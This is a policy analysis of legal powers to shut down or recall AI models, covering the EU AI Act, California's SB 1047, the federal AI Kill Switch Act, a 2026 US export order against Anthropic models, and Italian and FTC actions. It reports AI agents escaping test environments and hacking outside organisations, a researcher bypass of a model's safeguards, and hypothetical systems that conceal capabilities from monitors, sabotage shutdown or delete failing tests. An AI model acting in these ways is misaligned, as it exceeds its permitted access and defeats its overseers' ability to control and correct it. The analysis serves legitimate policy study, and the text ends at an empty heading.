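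### The record since 2 August 2026

The AI Office began enforcement with a small staff. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The two figures may cover mostly the same people. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office. The office can also draw on the scientific panel and ENISA.

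By 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

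The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

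Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients of the AI Office's requests. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the August requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, which would exclude both. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. The accounts are consistent if OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests later than most of the others, but the Commission has not published a list of recipients.

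On 11 September, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He added that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". The same day, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

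These incidents have exposed a possible gap in the Commission's powers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far those powers extend. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that testing is out of the Commission's reach because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that the exemption does not protect tests of a model already on the market.

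For a recall, the dispute matters mainly as a question of evidence. If Heron is on the market and breaks out of a test, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that customers' copies are dangerous too, whether or not the test broke any rule. If the escaped model is an unreleased successor, there is nothing to recall, and the Commission would have to rely on its less secure power to order interim measures.

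No request under Article 93 had become public by early December 2026. On 2 December, 100 days after the first information requests, Mätzler still described those requests as the main sign of active enforcement. The Act does not require the Commission to announce a request under Article 93, so it may have privately asked a provider to correct its paperwork or strengthen a safeguard. A recall of a widely used model would be much harder to keep quiet, because customers across the EU would lose access to it.

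## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and what has followed it?

California's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court to order a shutdown, but no official could have ordered one directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the AI safety laws that California and New York have passed since then don't require developers to have this ability. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would require it and also let a federal official order a shutdown.

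### Which models the bill covered

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act.

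Because a model had to pass both tests, coverage would have depended partly on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Training the model would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would cover it, but it would not cover an identical model trained at $1.40 per chip-hour, for about $97 million.

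A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

### The duty to be able to stop

Before training began, section 22603(a)(2) would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as stopping:

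- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

For the imaginary company Alder, this would have meant being able to stop training the next Heron and stop running every copy and modified version of the current one that it controlled. An EU recall could not stop the training.

The bill set no time limit for "promptly" and did not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown. From 2026, however, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying.

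The definition of derivatives seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition meant that if an insurer paid Alder $500 to fine-tune Heron on its claims records, Alder would not have needed the ability to shut down the resulting copy. The legislators can hardly have intended this, since unmodified copies counted whatever they cost, and a court might have read the clause less literally.

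Alder would also have had to decide in advance when to use the switch, because its safety protocol had to describe "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". Alder could have chosen the conditions, but it would have had to publish the protocol. It could have redacted the published version for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, but would have had to show the Attorney General the full version on request.

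During a shutdown, the developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the decision would have been its own. For example, if an electricity company used Heron to help balance its grid, Alder might have cut off its chat app immediately but given the company an hour to switch to a backup.

Section 22604 would have put a parallel duty on companies that operate computing clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about eleven and a half days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

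If Alder rented such a cluster, the cluster's operator would therefore also have had a shutdown switch. That could matter if Alder's own controls failed or its managers refused to act. The penalty for an operator's first violation would have been light, at most $50,000, which is 0.05% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

### What could the Attorney General or a court have ordered?

Section 22606 would have allowed the Attorney General to sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, a court order requiring someone to do something or stop doing it. Neither the Attorney General nor the Board of Frontier Models, which the bill would have created, could have ordered a shutdown directly.

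Section 22603(c) was the obvious basis for removing a model. It would have prohibited a developer from using a model or making it available, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause "critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to make Alder withdraw Heron if it was likely to help criminals shut down hospitals across California, but not if it only put one hospital's billing system at risk.

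A lawsuit could also have relied on Alder's own safety protocol, because the bill required developers to follow their protocols as written. If Alder had promised to shut Heron down after three successful attacks on hospitals but kept it running after the third, the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the promise. This would have given Alder an incentive to write vague conditions, although the bill required detailed ones.

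The bill would have allowed civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $20 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had not built a shutdown mechanism but its model had caused no harm and posed no such threat, a court could have ordered the developer to build one but could not have imposed these penalties.

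Under SB 1047, the government would have had to persuade a judge before it could stop a model, whereas the European Commission can request a recall first and defend it in court later. California's approach would have given developers more protection against a mistaken order. It would also have been somewhat slower, although courts can issue temporary orders quickly in an emergency.

### Did the shutdown duty threaten open-weight models?

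Early drafts of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, gave open-weight developers good reason to worry. The drafts defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer that "a person" held or controlled, without specifying that this person had to be the developer. On a strict reading, Alder would have been barred from publishing Heron's weights, because it could not have switched off a stranger's copy.

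A version from that spring, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), placed the duty on developers of a "nonderivative covered model". This exempted companies that only modified someone else's model, but left unclear which copies the original developer had to be able to stop. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two sets of amendments in June, the month Wiener limited the duty to derivatives that a developer controls. The final text applies the same limit to the model itself.

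Critics continued to object to the shutdown requirement after the amendment. Writing in Fortune in August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. She thought developers would hesitate to build on programs they had downloaded if they feared someone might delete them. Wiener replied to this kind of criticism that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models in their possession, not open models that had already left it.

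By then the bill's text supported Wiener. It neither required Alder to be able to delete a student's copy of Heron nor allowed anyone to order its deletion.

Critics had a better argument against section 22603(c), which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before publishing Heron's weights, Alder would have had to consider what strangers might do with the model after removing its safeguards, knowing that it could not take the weights back. That could well have deterred some releases, with or without the bill's shutdown provisions. Supporters could fairly answer that the bill was meant to deter the release of models likely to cause mass casualties.

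The amendment also weakened the shutdown duty. After publishing Heron's weights, Alder could have complied by switching off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running. A company that kept its weights private would have needed the ability to shut down every copy.

### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size. WGCU (2024), a public radio station in Florida, quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those it covered. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for important decisions, and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. WGCU reports that he was also concerned about burdening the state's leading AI companies.

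Newsom did not give the shutdown clause as a reason for his veto. His message referred only to "certain safeguards and policies" to prevent catastrophic harm. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary that supported the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this mostly meant having, publishing and following a safety policy.

Newsom's argument about size indirectly affects the shutdown duty. If small models can be just as dangerous, a law that requires a shutdown capability only for large ones leaves a gap. But that is an argument for covering more models, and Newsom would presumably have mentioned any objection to the shutdown duty itself.

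On 18 September 2026, after that summer's incidents with AI agents, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order directed the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up work on recent AI laws and could lead to a kill-switch requirement for companies (MyNewsLA, *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). Five days later, Newsom named the experts who would help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

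The order did not itself create the duty that SB 1047 would have imposed. A governor can tell state agencies to draft rules, but generally needs a statute to bind private companies. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) describes the kill switch more cautiously in its headline, as a proposal for the state to consider. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any such requirement would depend on his successor and the legislature.

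### What California and New York passed instead

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described a bill that would make developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, such as the theft of sensitive technical details. Newsom signed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. Large developers must adopt and publish a safety framework, but SB 53 does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

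New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models either. Perez finds this typical of state AI laws, which impose duties to report, assess or disclose but create no powers to interrupt a system.

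SB 53 could still support a shutdown, but only if the developer had promised one, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If Alder's framework promised to disable Heron under certain conditions, California could penalise Alder for breaking that promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which might be less than Heron earns in a day. Alder could also avoid the penalty by leaving the promise out of its framework.

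Reporting laws may help an authority learn sooner that a model is dangerous, but in California the authority would then have to rely on the company or find another law to use.

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a new package of AI bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the bills would temporarily ban self-improving AI and ensure that unsafe systems have emergency shutdown plans. One of them is state senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The legislature will start serious work on the package in January 2027. A duty to have a shutdown plan could be weaker than SB 1047's duty to be able to carry out a shutdown, depending on whether anyone has to test the plan.

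### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026 together with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it:

- operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it;
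- offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The revenue test would exempt a new company's first model, however dangerous, until the year after it became a commercial success.

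Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules on the four abilities companies must maintain: stopping a system's answers, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting it down. Suspending accounts would let Alder keep serving the insurer while blocking the criminals using Heron to attack hospitals. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

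The power to order these steps depends on a "covered incident". The Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that one of the following has occurred:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
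- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger is harder to meet when people misuse a model than when the model itself misbehaves. If criminals used Heron against hospitals, the Secretary would probably have to wait until the attacks had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as ordering the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text the risk of harm is not enough.

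The definition of loss of control, by contrast, sets no minimum level of harm. It also does not require the action to be risky, although Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. If a programmer asked Heron to fix software that was failing its tests, and Heron deleted the tests, the Secretary could argue that Heron had pursued an unintended goal. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting Heron down over deleted tests, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate. Stan considers it a drawback that the Trump administration would decide.

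It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the incident its sponsors cite most often, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the breach began during a test with an unreleased model.

The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which arguably no longer applies once a model has reached the open internet. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports that the agent combined the unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole episode. Congress could remove the doubt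 by specifying that the exception ends when a model leaves the test environment.

### Records, review and penalties

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how the system was running, so that investigators could study what happened and the company could restart the model later. The company would also have to notify its users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this, for example through an inspection, and report to Congress.

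The company would have 48 hours after receiving the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. Under a draft bill from Anthropic that Politico published in October, the government would have to go to court before it could block a model.

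The bill does not limit how long an order lasts or specify what a company must show to get it lifted. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that orders could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. The department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for individual orders.

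Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model could lose a full year of that revenue in 25 days. Other violations, including failing to maintain the four abilities, could cost up to $2 million a day.

### How the two bills compare

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
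|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs, or a large enough fine-tune | More than $100 million of computing power |
| Size of company | No minimum | At least $500 million in revenue from the model in the previous year |
| Start of the duty | Before training begins | Once the rules apply and the company meets the revenue test |
| What the company must be able to stop | Training, the model, and derivatives that a developer controls | The system, its users' access, and particular accounts |
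| Copies outside the company's control | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Cloud companies | Must be able to shut down large customers' resources | Covered only if they meet the general definition |
| Who can compel a shutdown | A court, at the Attorney General's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What justifies it | A violation, such as offering a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A covered incident that has already occurred |
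| Critical infrastructure | The developer weighs the disruption during a shutdown | The department considers the disruption when writing rules |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Records | Safety protocol, test results and audit reports | Weights and telemetry, after an order |
| Review | A judge decides before any order | Reconsideration and court review after the order |
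| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute costs, then 30% for later violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |

SB 1047 would have applied earlier in a model's life than the federal bill, and a court could have acted on a serious risk before anyone was hurt. The federal bill would allow a faster response after an incident, because an official could issue an order without first going to court. For example, the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day Heron started resisting its operators' instructions. SB 1047 would have been more useful if testers merely found that Heron could help attackers kill people.

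The federal bill also leaves out the amendment meant to settle the open-weight dispute in California. It would require companies to be able to "shut down such technology", without limiting this to copies they control. The bill might not cover a company that only publishes weights, since a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service. But Alder, which sells access to Heron and also publishes its weights, could face a duty it cannot meet.

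In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu justified the urgency by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", so he seems not to have had downloaded copies in mind. The department could exclude those copies through its rules, because it must consider how companies make their weights available, but adding "controlled by the covered entity" to the bill would be simpler.

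### Will Congress pass it?

By late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the House had held no recorded vote on it. Twelve other House members had cosponsored it by 19 October, but only two of them, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, were Republicans. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

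Ted Lieu's position will be stronger in the new Congress. House Democrats, who will have the majority, elected him caucus chair on 18 November. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that he was still promoting a kill switch in December while preparing a wider AI safety bill.

A competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That list does not include a duty to be able to shut down a model, but a developer could argue that a duty to publish a shutdown plan is a form of risk transparency. If the bill passed, California might therefore be free to require that developers can shut down their models, but not that they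 publish a plan for doing so. In November, Trahan outlined a different version that would let states keep stricter laws, although she had not yet published the bill text.

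## Which other laws have taken AI models offline?

A US export-control order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also made companies delete models derived from people's photographs. None of these laws was written to deal with dangerous AI models. Vietnam, South Korea and China do have powers written for AI, but they apply to finished systems and services. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found only one binding provision for general-purpose models, Article 93 of the EU AI Act.

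### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and met no objection.

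Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said officials had learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without needing the threat.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration treated the bypass as a national-security threat, but Anthropic considered it minor.

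The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him that a letter was coming.

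The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### Why did everyone lose access?

The order's terms would have allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order also took effect immediately.

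Suppose the imaginary company Alder received the same letter about its model, Heron. Alder would have to cut off a Canadian nurse working in Chicago on a temporary visa, but an American student in Lyon could keep access. Alder can estimate both users' locations from their internet addresses, but sorting them by location would get both cases wrong. Email addresses and payment cards don't establish who must lose access either.

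The insurer that has built a claims assistant on Heron is a harder case because, even if the company is American, some of the employees who use the assistant may be foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the restriction could extend to employees and contractors who used the models through a company's internal tools.

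Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Checking their passports or residence papers would have taken far longer than an evening. Violating export-control law can bring criminal as well as civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them from the weights might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

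The government seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. The order legally restricted who could receive the models, but it worked as a recall, and Anthropic used the word "recalling" in its objection.

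### What happened at the cloud resellers?

AWS had offered its customers Fable 5 both through Bedrock and through a platform that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Amazon controls the copies on Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off access there.

Amazon quickly agreed to revoke access to both models. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to do so "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the AWS status notice and gives the notice's time as 9:26 p.m. Eastern. Claude Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models on Bedrock kept working.

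GitHub, which offers Claude models in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot the same day and referred customers to Anthropic's statement (GitHub, 2026).

The resellers' cooperation is weak evidence of what a reluctant reseller would do. Amazon had raised the original alarm, and no reseller had much to gain from defying the government over a three-day-old model. Commerce had addressed its letter to Anthropic, so a reluctant reseller could have argued that the licence requirement did not bind it.

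Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for software that might call the models under another name, or switch to them automatically when a first choice failed. It also warned that moving to a different model could require new testing or break promises they had made to their own customers.

### What was the legal basis?

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

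Export rules normally require a licence for items on a public list or for particular users and uses. The bureau can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for something that didn't need one before. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to bar every foreign national in the world from a product.

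In principle, Anthropic could have applied for licences. The requirement would last until the bureau revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce relied on two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns the risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not say there what military-intelligence use it feared.

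The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for such technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what evidence he had and whether other models had the same capability.

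Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, testified at a hearing in July that no interagency review took place and that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off that licence applications get from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation may be enough for an order under section 744.22, but it doesn't answer the House members' point that the 2018 Act has its own notice process.

### Would it have survived in court?

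Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Someone who chats with Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Past practice supports the doubters. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

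Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, known as distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from the code that a computer runs to something like the programmer's source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with a model a controlled release.

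Rozenshtein has suggested the government could also argue that some of a model's answers count as technology under export law. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build software for cyberattacks might qualify. But Commerce imposed its requirement on the two models, not on dangerous answers, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items.

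The order was easiest to defend as it applied to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But an order limited to those employees would have left the public service running.

The letter's drafting was also a problem. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible, but was writing before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

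Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release of it. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies' actions, so challengers generally have to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The department lifted the requirement a week after the suit began, which removed most of the practical reason for a ruling.

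The part of the order that covered ordinary users looks vulnerable to legal challenge. But if Anthropic had kept the models online on 12 June, it would have risked prosecution on a legal theory that no court had tested.

### How did the models come back?

Anthropic recovered its models through negotiation. It sent engineers to Washington, where the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency examined its changes to the safeguards. According to the US official cited by Axios, both agencies found the first changes inadequate and asked for more, and the heads of several agencies then gradually gave their approval.

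Mythos 5 returned before the public version. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public version, but Anthropic knew exactly who those users were.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft was to follow "as quickly as possible", so their customers could wait longer than Anthropic's own.

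Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, to quickly report significant weaknesses in its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The order may influence companies that never receive such an order themselves. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that scheme. In late June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that OpenAI did so under protest and that the request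 rested on voluntary agreements. One person described the new arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Data protection: ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives national authorities an indirect way to shut down an AI service. Under Article 58(2)(f), they can temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot with user accounts can't run without processing such data, so a ban can force the company to take it offline.

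Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, appeared to have no legal basis for gathering so much personal data to train its models, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately and covered the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to EUR 20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

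OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. In April, the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of these changes for the service to return on 28 April. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI had a published list of conditions to meet.

The order stopped only ChatGPT, and only in Italy. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, remained available there, and people could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN.

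DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect.

By then, the DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it. The order also had no effect on copies of the R1 model, whose weights DeepSeek had published ten days earlier, because running R1 on a home computer sent no data to DeepSeek.

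Data-protection law would be a poor tool against a model that is dangerous but breaks no data-protection rules. If Heron helped criminals break into hospital networks but Alder handled everyone's data lawfully, the Garante would have no breach to act on. But if Alder had trained Heron on unlawfully collected data, an authority might be able to do more than close the service. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that they could in some cases order a company to erase the model itself.

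### Deletion orders in the United States

The FTC has used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, to obtain orders requiring companies to delete unlawfully obtained data and the models they built with it.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its face recognition feature, used their photos to develop the technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021 and finalized that May, Everalbum had to delete those former users' photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

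The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, concerned face recognition in its shops. According to the FTC, the system wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters thousands of times between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. It also agreed to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell others who had received the images to do the same.

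A deletion order is more drastic than a recall. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 because it still had the weights, whereas Everalbum would have had to retrain its models on other data.

The FTC's orders came too late to serve as emergency measures. Everalbum had closed its app and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition before they settled. Both companies agreed to the terms, so the cases do not establish whether a court would impose deletion on a company that fought it. The agency might hesitate to seek deletion of a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, especially if only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

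### Powers written for AI in Vietnam, South Korea and China

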